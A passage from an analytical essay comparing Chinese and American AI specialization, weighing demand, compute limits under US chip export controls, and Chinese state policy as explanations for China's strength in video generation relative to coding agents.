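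Later investors were thinking of the world market. Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), the filing on the share sale, lists the global prospects of AI video among the reasons for the price. The founder of one participating investment firm told 每日经济新闻 that Kling had good prospects internationally. A person close to Kling did not expect it to break even in any quarter until the end of 2028, so expected sales will matter more than actual sales for some years.

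### MiniMax, ByteDance and the world market

MiniMax is a better example of a company that relies on customers abroad. It has no Chinese short-video platform to fund it, and it attributes its quick international growth to launching products in all its markets at once. Customers abroad provided more than 70% of its revenue in 2025, and its Chinese sales began to grow rapidly only in 2026. Revenue from neither group came close to covering its costs, and in the first half of 2026 MiniMax relied mainly on outside funding to meet its cash needs.

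ByteDance fits the home-market explanation more closely. Chinese studios were paying large sums for Seedance 2.0 while its release abroad was still delayed, although legal pressure from Hollywood explains that order as much as Chinese demand does. ByteDance is also exporting short dramas. Its overseas drama app, PineDrama, passed 100 million downloads in less than a year, according to 降噪NoNoise. If foreign audiences take up this Chinese viewing habit, foreign studios will want the same tools.

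Foreign demand alone can't explain why Chinese companies do well in video, because American companies can sell to the same customers. At the rates in the table, Kling earns about $350 million a year outside China. Runway earns less than that worldwide, even after doubling its annualized revenue in five months. There must be some reason foreign video customers are more valuable to a Chinese developer than to an American one.

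Weak demand for software in China could be part of the answer, along with foreign distrust, which makes Chinese coding agents harder to sell abroad than Chinese video generators. American buyers worry about Zhipu's ties to Beijing, for example, and the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in 2025. American developers can sell coding agents to firms at home, but Chinese developers may find video customers abroad the easiest to win.

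## Computing power as the rival explanation

A shortage of compute could be another reason, unrelated to Chinese viewing habits, why video customers are worth more to Chinese developers than to American ones. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese AI companies have smaller budgets than American ones. On this view, they can't match the largest general models, so they use their chips for cheap, efficient or narrow models, such as video generators.

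The cost of training makes it plausible. Engineers estimate the number of calculations in a training run as

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model reads. Suppose a general model has 200 billion parameters and reads 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. With 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, running at 40% of their top speed, a developer would finish in about ten weeks. With 1,000 of them it would take almost two years, and competitors would have released better models by then. A company with so few chips would do better to train a smaller model.

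Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese laboratories short of compute, especially start-ups. According to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland review, developers adapted by making their models calculate more efficiently, trading some accuracy for speed and lower cost, and releasing open-weight models to gain users. These adaptations are consistent with the low prices of Chinese coding models, but none is specific to video.

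### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of the machines used to make them. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, loosened one rule. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau judges each application to sell China Nvidia's H200, or a comparable or weaker chip, on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. The most advanced chips remained banned. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the licenses come with strict conditions and that American tariffs on the same class of chips rose at the same time.

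Chinese companies could also look for chips abroad. On May 31, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license to receive advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting them was still allowed. BIS had held since 2009 that letting someone use a computer remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

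A new rule closed most of this loophole on November 19. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. With that many, the training run above would take about two and a half years. Data centers that already provide more than this have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, unless the buyer is an American company.

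The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of social media companies. ByteDance can therefore keep renting restricted chips abroad to choose which clips TikTok users see, but a data center that wanted new chips to help ByteDance train Seedance on a large scale would need a license.

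Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026), enough for about a million H100s if each takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers linked to one company, Megaspeed, were sent on to other countries (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). With rented and diverted chips, Chinese developers had more compute than one would expect under the ban. The November rule is also too recent to explain any of the 2026 rankings.

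### Investment in both countries

Both money and chips limit Chinese developers. The Rhodium Group expects Chinese firms to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and puts American data center investment at about $800 billion, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026). The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports a similar estimate from the investment company Capital Group. The last row of the table comes from Stanford's AI Index, as reported in China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*.

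| What the estimate counts | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure (China) and data centers (US), 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 5.8 |
| Capital spending of large technology companies, 2026 | $118 billion | $791 billion | 6.7 |
| The same, 2025 | $57 billion | $425 billion | 7.5 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | about $12 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 |

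The 23-to-1 ratio in private investment exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funds and what companies like ByteDance spend from their own income. The other rows suggest that American companies are spending six or seven times as much as Chinese ones. The American companies also started ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

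The spending gap is just as wide between the companies that make video generators. ByteDance raised its 2026 spending plan from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), and Kuaishou plans to spend 26 billion yuan (about $3.9 billion), DoNews reports. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend $195 to $205 billion, according to Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions*. That is more than all Chinese firms together will spend, by Rhodium's estimate. At that rate, Alphabet would spend the equivalent of Kuaishou's annual budget in about a week. These figures cover whole companies, and no public breakdown shows how much goes to video.

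More generous chip licenses would not close this gap quickly. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of 2026, after a surplus of 170 billion a year earlier. Rhodium expects both access to finance and the supply of chips to limit Chinese AI investment. Five of the largest American companies added $163 billion in net debt in the same half-year, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, so part of their advantage comes from lenders who expect future demand rather than from current sales.

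### What video costs

If compute were simply scarce in China, we would expect Chinese companies to be weak in video, because generating it takes so much computing. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, so a clip of *n* tokens that the model refines *s* times takes

$$C\approx 2Nns$$

In the Nvidia test described earlier, the model processed all 72,000 tokens of a five-second clip 40 times. A language model of the same size that writes a 1,000-token answer processes each token once, so the clip takes 2,880 times as much computing. DoNews similarly reports that a few seconds of video take as much computing as ChatGPT needs to answer more than a thousand complex questions. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the square of their number, so long clips take even more computing.

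Coding agents are expensive too. On Arena's coding index, the leading American model cost $33.11 per job, which would buy less than four minutes of video at ByteDance's price of about 1 yuan per second. ByteDance's spokesman estimated that video used only about 10% of the company's computing power. So video costs more than chat, but not necessarily more than the work in which American companies lead.

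Video models may even take less computing power to train than language models. Developers rarely publish training figures, but Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used up to 16,000 H100 chips to train its largest language model and up to 6,144 for its video generator, Movie Gen. In 2025 the company HPC-AI Tech trained a small open-weight video model, Open-Sora 2.0, for about $200,000, starting from an existing image model. But the best video generators have grown since then, and even ByteDance had to weigh the size of its video model against its supply of chips.

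A company with few chips may therefore train an excellent video generator but struggle to run it for millions of people. ByteDance had this trouble in the spring of 2026. The day after OpenAI announced the end of Sora, ByteDance's video app Jimeng withdrew a discount for premium members, raising the price of a 15-second clip from 45 credits to 120. About a week later, it began selling faster access to Seedance 2.0 at 210 credits per clip. DoNews interprets the increases as a way to save compute for customers willing to pay for quality and a shorter wait.

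Narrow models take less compute to train, but that doesn't explain why Chinese companies chose video over music, translation or reading medical scans. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China's strategy as tailoring models to specific commercial demands, which should pay off sooner than building the most advanced general models. If so, the shortage of compute encourages Chinese companies to make narrow models, and their customers determine which ones.

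A strong coding model can also make some kinds of video without a video generator. DoNews describes users who ask Claude Opus 5.5 for a promotional film. The model writes code that draws and animates the film, which cost about $2 in one case, and a user can change a color or a chart by editing a few lines. This works for diagrams and moving text but not for actors' faces. So American companies can win some video customers with the compute they devoted to coding.

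### Opportunity cost

The cost of using compute for video includes its opportunity cost, which is what the same compute could have earned elsewhere. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | One unit of compute earns in coding | One unit of compute earns in video | Coding revenue lost per $1 of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $10 | $2 | $5.00 |
| Country B | $2 | $1.50 | $1.33 |

Country A earns more from both products, but Country B gives up less by making video. Economists say B has a comparative advantage in video, and the measure called revealed comparative advantage is named after this idea.

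At these prices, even B would earn more from coding. But if A's companies use all their compute for coding, fewer video generators are on sale and the price of video rises. Suppose it rises to *p* times its old level. A country earns more from video once

$$p>\frac{\text{coding revenue per unit}}{\text{video revenue per unit}}$$

which is 1.33 in B and 5 in A. If the price doubles, a unit of compute in B earns $3 in video and $2 in coding, so B's companies switch. In A it earns $4 in video and still $10 in coding, so A's companies don't.

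This condition doesn't depend on how many chips each country has. If B lost half its chips, each remaining one would still earn the same, and if all its chips became 20% slower, revenue from both products would fall equally. A shortage of compute therefore leads to specialization only if it reduces earnings from coding more than earnings from video. It may well do so, because the best coding agents need very large training runs and business customers pay much more for the best agent than for one that fails more often.

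Demand can have the same effect on its own. If firms in country B were willing to pay $8 instead of $2 for the coding work of one unit of compute, B would lose $5.33 of coding revenue for every dollar it earned from video. Country A would then have the comparative advantage in video, although neither country's chips had changed.

### OpenAI and Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was closing Sora, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Thehuman2ai's *OpenAI shuts down Sora* (2026) reports that the app was to close on April 26 and that developers were to lose access to the model on September 24. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT and ended a deal with Disney worth about $1 billion.

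OpenAI said that demand for compute was growing and that the Sora team would continue researching world simulation for robotics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he loved Sora but that OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Asplund's *Why Sora failed* reports that OpenAI moved Sora's chips to coding and business products to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) also cites strong competition and skeptical investors.

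Estimates of Sora's running costs differ greatly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts them at about $1 million a day, while thehuman2ai puts them at $15 million. Thehuman2ai also reports that a ten-second clip cost $1.30 and that Sora had under 500,000 active users by the end. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 1.5 clips per user a day, and $15 million for about 23. The lower figure is easier to believe for early 2026, though the higher one may describe an earlier peak.

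How much compute the closure could have freed depends on which estimate is right. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, or about 1.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in February, which Asplund puts at $25 billion. Fifteen million dollars a day would be about 22%. If the lower figure is right, OpenAI may have gained more by freeing the chips and staff needed to train the next version of Sora.

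Either way, Sora earned very little from its compute. Its total revenue was about $2.1 million. If it cost $1 million a day (the lower estimate) throughout its six months, it earned roughly one cent per dollar of running costs. ByteDance earned more than three dollars for each dollar it spent running Seedance 2.0, if the lowest outside estimate of its gross margin is right.

Sora was mainly a social app for consumers, while ByteDance sold Seedance to drama studios and advertisers. The United States has film studios too, but DoNews reports that Sora's results were too unpredictable for professional work. OpenAI's poor earnings from video therefore show that it had a more profitable use for its chips, as the opportunity-cost explanation requires, not that American demand was weak.

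In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing Sora's return with a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would adapt Sora for professional filmmakers and OpenAI would receive shares in it. The two sides had not decided whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. Such a deal would fit the opportunity-cost explanation well, because it would let OpenAI profit from Sora without using its own chips.

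Google and Elon Musk's xAI kept developing video while OpenAI was cutting projects that needed many servers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* describes a "quiet renaissance" of video start-ups. These companies have the same home market as OpenAI, so opportunity cost depends on the company as well as the country. Google can pay for both video and coding, and a start-up that makes only video has no coding business to give up.

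### Separating demand from compute

Demand and compute are hard to separate because AI companies buy chips with money from customers. Goujon and colleagues argue that sufficient demand lets companies pay for research and justifies the capital for larger projects. If Chinese firms paid more for software, Chinese developers could afford more compute, so part of the compute gap results from weaker demand. Export controls, however, limit what a Chinese company can buy no matter how many customers it has.

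Comparing companies within China provides a limited test of this explanation. If compute determined who makes the best video model, ByteDance should always be ahead of Kuaishou and MiniMax, which have far smaller budgets. But both companies have been ahead of ByteDance at times. Companies may need a minimum amount of compute to compete in video, but above that minimum other things seem to matter more.

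If a shortage of computing power pushed Chinese developers towards video, it should do the same in Europe, which also has little compute. Europe's best-known AI developer, the French company Mistral, makes mainly language and coding models. But Germany's Black Forest Labs specializes in images, so a proper test would have to count all European developers and measure what their customers buy.

Knowing which chips companies use for which work would also help. Training a large general model requires thousands of fast chips linked together, while a few older chips can generate a video clip. If Chinese companies mostly run video on chips that are unsuitable for large training runs, they are probably turning to video because better chips are scarce. If they take their best chips away from language models when studios place large orders, demand is the better explanation.

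The export rules provide the most promising test because they change the supply of compute without changing what Chinese viewers and firms want to buy. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or canceled after the November rule, and it suggests that Chinese laboratories may move training home while running their models abroad. If compute shapes what they specialize in, laboratories that relied on rented foreign chips should shift effort from large general models to narrower ones, such as video generators, after the February deadline. Large sales of H200s to China should have the opposite effect. If demand matters more, either change should affect the overall quality of Chinese models but leave the balance between video and coding largely unchanged.

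## State policy as the rival explanation

Export controls limit what companies in other countries can buy. Governments can also influence their own AI companies by funding developers, buying their products, keeping foreign competitors out, or setting rules on data, copyright and content. Any of these policies could create a national specialty if it helps one kind of AI more than others.

Krugman's model gives a rough idea of how strong the first three are. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and each firm needs $1 million a year, as in the earlier example, but each country has 1.1 million customers who spend $100 each.

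| What the home state does | Firms at home | Firms abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 110 |
| Pays 5% of each home firm's costs | 140 | 87 |
| Buys software itself, adding 20% to home demand | 154 | 88 |
| Bans foreign products | 220 | 0 |

With the subsidy, the home country exports about $49 million of software and imports about $26 million. In the earlier example, 20% more customers at home produced almost the same trade, with exports of $47 million and imports of $27 million. Trade figures alone therefore can't show whether more customers or a subsidy attracted the firms.

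The ban has the largest effect because home firms no longer share domestic customers with foreign firms but can still sell abroad. The effect disappears if the other country also bans foreign products, and each country is back to 110 firms.

Rules can help or hinder AI development. A law that makes training data cheaper acts like a subsidy, while a limit on how long people may play games reduces demand.

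### Money for developers

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched a program called AI Plus. Its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) lists six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The document sets targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council also promises public funding, long-term capital and government purchases. A related document on manufacturing, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls for the industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

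Much of AI Plus aims to get people and firms to use AI, so it tries to increase demand as well as supply. According to Luong, the Chinese government also subsidizes access to models, partly because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. On the supply side, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half.

The national plan for 2026 to 2030 is more specific about technology. EUCLERA's English version of the *15th Five-Year Plan* lists embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, as an industry of the future, alongside quantum technology and fusion power. The plan calls for shared training sites for robots, models that combine a "large brain" with a "small brain," and faster commercialization of humanoids. It also promises more government purchases of products that Chinese companies have developed themselves.

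The Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, 凤凰网 reported. In chips and servers their share was 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14%. The state's share outside chips and servers must therefore be below 25%. It would be about 18% if chips and servers received a quarter of all the money, and 3% if they received half. The Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state effort would concentrate on chips rather than on the leading model developers.

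These figures may understate the state's influence, because much of the money in China that looks private is partly public. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds supplied 41% of the capital in private equity and venture funds in 2023, and that government-led funds and state-owned companies together supplied 78%. According to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford research center, government venture funds get most of their money from taxes, land sales and state-owned companies or banks. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the terms attached to such money now have a disproportionate influence on what companies build.

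Some of the state's money, though, reached the best-known model developers after they had succeeded. In May 2026 China Daily reported that Moonshot had gained several state-backed investors, including a Beijing AI fund and the telephone company China Mobile. The state's semiconductor fund was in talks to lead an investment in DeepSeek, which had become famous more than a year earlier. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes that deal as DeepSeek's first outside funding. Until then, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek had paid for its work.

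American policy is moving in a similar direction. The Wire China also reports that the Trump administration, which already holds a government stake in the chipmaker Intel, discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other developers. CSIS sees this as a preference for picking winning firms, whereas Chinese policy often supports whole sectors, and local governments provide about 80% of that support. When many cities each back their own robot maker, the result is many competing companies and low profits. In electric cars, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

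### The police as a customer

The best evidence on state purchases comes from facial recognition. A police force that hires a company to search its camera footage pays the company and also gives it access to footage of faces from many angles, which is hard to get elsewhere. The company might use that footage, or software trained on it, to make a product for shops. But police work might also take up so many of its engineers that it makes fewer products for other customers.

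In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested which effect was larger. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

Companies that won contracts were older and had already released more software than those that didn't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead took companies whose first contract was with a public security agency, such as a police department, and compared them with one another. They called a contract "data-rich" if local government bodies had already bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if those bodies had bought fewer.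 Companies with data-rich contracts probably gained access to much more footage.

The outcome was the number of programs each company registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Beraja and colleagues labeled 13,000 programs by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into commercial, government and general products. They then estimated

$$y_{it}=\sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}D_i+\sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it}+\alpha_t+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

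where *y* is the number of commercial programs that company *i* had released by half-year *t*. *T* marks how many half-years before or after its first contract the company was, and *D* is 1 if that contract was data-rich. The term *γ* removes lasting differences between companies, *α* removes changes that affected the whole industry, and *ε* is whatever remains. The coefficients *β*₂ give the change around a data-scarce contract, and *β*₁ gives the additional change around a data-rich one.

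| Three years after the first contract | Commercial programs | Government programs |
|---|---|---|
| Increase with a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Additional increase with a data-rich contract | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Additional increase, as a percentage | 20.2% | 51.9% |

The data-rich group released more software for both kinds of customer, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. The estimate for commercial programs is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.9.

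Beraja and colleagues checked whether companies with data-rich contracts differed in other ways. They found no difference in the two groups' output trends before the contracts, and the result held when they allowed for each company's age, capital and earlier output, the contract's value and the area's wealth. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a company's home province, made little difference, which counts against political connections as the explanation. Companies with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and moving data, so they may have learned to handle large datasets. But allowing for a company's earlier experience with such software barely changed the main result, so the footage or the trained algorithms probably helped directly.

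One weakness of the study is that Beraja and colleagues inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not observe what each company received or was allowed to reuse. Another is that they counted programs, which is a weak measure of how accurate the software was, although the result held when they counted only major releases.

The effect was also small compared with the industry's total output. For the 387 companies in the study whose first contract was data-rich, the additional data led to an average of 1.9 more commercial programs each, or about 720 in total, while the industry had registered more than 46,000. Data-scarce contracts also provided some footage, so the full effect of government data was larger. But China already specialized in computer vision research in the 2000s, before any of these contracts, so police purchases more likely strengthened that specialty than created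 it.

Because state purchases count as domestic demand, this study supports the demand explanation, at least for data from customers. It does not isolate the effect of the money, because the 5.8 programs that followed a data-scarce contract may have come from the payment or from growth that would have happened anyway. *AI-tocracy*, a follow-up study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, shows that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, so the demand had a cause outside the industry and was not simply a response to better products.

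American defense agencies have also been important early customers. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for SAGE, a computer network for air defense, and the company that wrote its software employed hundreds of programmers when the country had few. Military purchases therefore helped create the profession that now buys coding agents, but they matter much less to the agents themselves. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million would be 0.5% of OpenAI's 2026 annualized revenue.

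### A closed home market

China has blocked YouTube and Facebook since 2009, so when short video became popular in the 2010s, Chinese viewers watched it on Chinese apps. If foreign apps would otherwise have had 60% of the viewing, blocking them gives Chinese companies two and a half times the audience they would have had, with no increase in total viewing. The viewers' interest is genuine, but policy determines which companies earn money and collect data from it. Goujon and colleagues call the protected home market one of China's two structural advantages, along with its production capacity.

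India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there, but left its market open to American companies. Instagram introduced its short-video feature in India within days, and YouTube first tested its own there that September. Indian apps gained users too, but American companies took much of the audience. Heavy viewing was not enough to make India a leader in video generation when foreign companies could serve the viewers.

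Protection from foreign competitors doesn't fully explain the success of China's video companies either. TikTok won more than a billion users in countries where it competed with YouTube and Instagram, so ByteDance can succeed without a closed market. ByteDance also had to compete with Kuaishou and Tencent at home, so protection can't have made it complacent.

Neither a closed market nor domestic demand can explain on its own why China did better in video than in coding. China's filters block ChatGPT and Claude as well as YouTube, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. These barriers protect Chinese coding models from American competition, although many Chinese programmers get around them. But protection brought video companies more money, because Chinese viewers' attention was worth a great deal to advertisers, while Chinese firms spent little on software.

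China also protected business software less than video in the years before AI. Chinese firms could buy Microsoft Office, and for years Chinese engineers designed chips mostly with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Germany's Siemens. China's strong video apps and weak software industry could therefore partly result from which markets it opened to foreign competitors.

The United States has closed parts of its market to Chinese products. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business, and a joint venture in which ByteDance has a minority stake took over in January 2026. A 100% tariff keeps out Chinese electric cars, and a 2025 rule bans Chinese software in connected cars, starting with 2027 models.

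American restrictions on drones are older, so their effects are easier to judge. The Army stopped using DJI's drones in 2017, and Congress later barred other federal agencies from buying Chinese ones. These rules applied only to the government, so households could still buy from DJI. The restrictions may help explain why Skydio gave up on consumers, but they did not produce a leading American consumer drone maker. In December 2025 American regulators stopped approving most new foreign drone models, which extends the protection to the consumer market.

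### Rules on games, short dramas and data

In DigiChina's *Forum*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang disputes the common view that China promotes technology through subsidies and that law hardly matters. Regulation can also hold an industry back, and Beijing has repeatedly restricted the entertainment that supposedly made China good at video.

Games need a license to be sold in China. Regulators issued no licenses for most of 2018 or from July 2021 to April 2022. In August 2021 they limited children to an hour of online play on Fridays, weekends and holidays. This limit had little direct effect on revenue, since players under 16 accounted for only 2.6% of what Tencent's customers in China spent on games. The license freeze probably had a larger effect. In 2022, spending on games in China fell by about 10%, to 266 billion yuan.

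These restrictions could help explain why China has no clear lead in AI for games. But relative to software sales, China spends about four times as much on games as the United States, and a 10% fall hardly changes that. Fear of new rules may have done more damage than the rules did. When regulators proposed limits on in-game spending in December 2023, NetEase lost about a quarter of its stock market value in a day. The regulators later withdrew the proposal. A company that expects such surprises has less reason to invest in AI that will take years to pay off.

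Short dramas faced restrictions too. In a campaign that began in late 2022, the broadcasting regulator had platforms remove more than 25,000 of them, mostly for vulgar or violent content. Since June 2024 every drama has needed official registration or a platform's approval, with stricter review for more expensive ones. GMT8 Press reports that the regulator also funds high-quality projects about history, culture and real life. Audiences kept growing throughout, so the state restrained or tried to steer this demand but did not create it.

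Data policy has likewise favored other fields. The five-year plan calls for high-quality datasets on energy, transportation, manufacturing, education, health care and finance. Luong notes that China officially treats data as a factor of production, like land or labor, and lets companies record it as an asset. That helps a factory owner borrow against machine records more than it helps a studio train on other people's films.

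Looser copyright enforcement may still have helped Chinese video developers, as the dispute over Seedance suggests, but official policy is to strengthen protection. EHangzhou's *China unveils copyright plan for 2026-30* (2026) reports that the government plans to update copyright rules for AI and increase protection for games, audiovisual works and industrial software. If stronger protection causes Chinese video models to lose ground, that would be evidence that weak enforcement contributed to their success.

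### What the plans named and when

If state policy created China's specialties, official plans should have named them before Chinese companies did well in them, and the other fields those plans favored should also have advanced.

| Field | Early official support or limits | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | national investment fund, 2014 | still dependent on imports |
| Industrial software | named in Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan | still on the list of needed breakthroughs |
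| Facial recognition | a state-selected "national team" of companies, from 2017 | among the leaders |
| Humanoid robots | ministry guidelines, 2023 | about 90% of world shipments in 2025 |
| AI agents | AI Plus, 2025 | best model 18th on Arena in November |
| Video generation | not named in the six fields of AI Plus | first on Arena in April, sixth in November |
| Games | repeated restrictions, 2018 to 2023 | close to the United States |

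Video generation fits the policy explanation worst. By 2019 the national team had 15 members, each with an assigned field such as driverless cars, speech or medical imaging. The camera maker Hikvision was assigned video, but this meant recognizing what appears in camera footage. Neither ByteDance nor Kuaishou was a member. In 2025 the AI Plus document mentioned entertainment only briefly, in a list of services that also included housekeeping and child care. It did encourage AI for cultural content, but Kuaishou's Kling had already been on sale for a year. Official praise came later, in a March 2026 article on a Chinese government website that celebrated short dramas and online games for captivating audiences abroad.

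General support for AI, such as cheap electricity or university training, could have helped developers of video models. But Chinese developers of coding models had access to the same support, so it doesn't explain the difference between video and coding.

Humanoid robots fit the state-policy explanation much better. The ministry's guidelines called for mass production by 2025, state purchases rose sharply in 2024, and sales took off in 2025. The state was both investor and customer before there was much other demand.

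The AI Plus target for agents is too recent to count for or against the policy explanation. It also measures how many people use agents, so China could reach it with agents less capable than American ones.

Chips have received much more money, but results have been modest. The national fund has raised about 690 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014. Yet BOFIT reports that China imported $362 billion of integrated circuits and similar parts in the first seven months of 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Most of the increase came from higher prices, since the number of integrated circuits rose only about 8%. Many of these chips leave China again inside phones and computers, so the import figure overstates how much China itself depends on foreign suppliers.

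Governments often fund the fields where their country is weakest, so China's lag in chips doesn't show that state funding fails. American export controls have also made it harder for China to catch up. Whether Chinese companies have narrowed the gap is a better measure of the funding. They have in memory chips, where CXMT and YMTC both gained world market share as larger rivals concentrated on memory for AI servers.

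## Whether a national specialty matters for power and security

Governments support AI partly because they expect it to make their countries safer and more influential. People who complain about turning gunpowder into fireworks assume that coding agents serve these goals and video generators don't. Whether they are right depends first on how far skill in one kind of AI carries over to others. If it carries over easily, work on AI for short dramas could lead to better robots, and work on AI for business software could lead to better tools for breaking into computers.

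### How closely test scores move together

Researchers look for such carry-over by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. In the simplest version, model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

$$z_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+u_{ij}$$

where *g* is the model's general ability, *λ* measures how much the benchmark depends on it, and *u* covers everything else. If the scores and general ability all have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their *λ*s. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies this approach to 156 language models and ten benchmarks. General ability explained 75% of the differences in scores. Every *λ* was above 0.76, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of the tests.

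Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into categories such as math and coding and compared how they rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another about 80% of the time when the benchmarks are in the same category, and about 75% of the time when they are in different ones.

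Much of this agreement comes from the passage of time, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by twelve benchmarks, and for 59.6% after adjusting for release dates. The size of this drop is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from no drop to one of 33 percentage points. But the adjusted figure is the better guide to Chinese and American models that compete in the same month, because they are about the same age.

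These results suggest that a developer whose models are good at coding will usually have good models for other text tasks. They don't show that a good video generator leads to a good coding agent. Zhu left out the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had been tested on it, and none of the three studies covers models that generate video. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can score low on its general index even if it is very capable in its own field.

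Even among language models, some differences remain after allowing for general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weaker pattern in which models do well at agent tasks but worse at vision and math. Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. Still, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a method for putting all models on one scale, notes that one number can't fully describe a model.

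Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores mostly rise together. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be paying to improve each skill separately because customers want all of them. If developers are paying for each skill separately, domestic demand has more influence on what a country's models do well, but each specialty is less useful outside its own field.

### From video generators to robots

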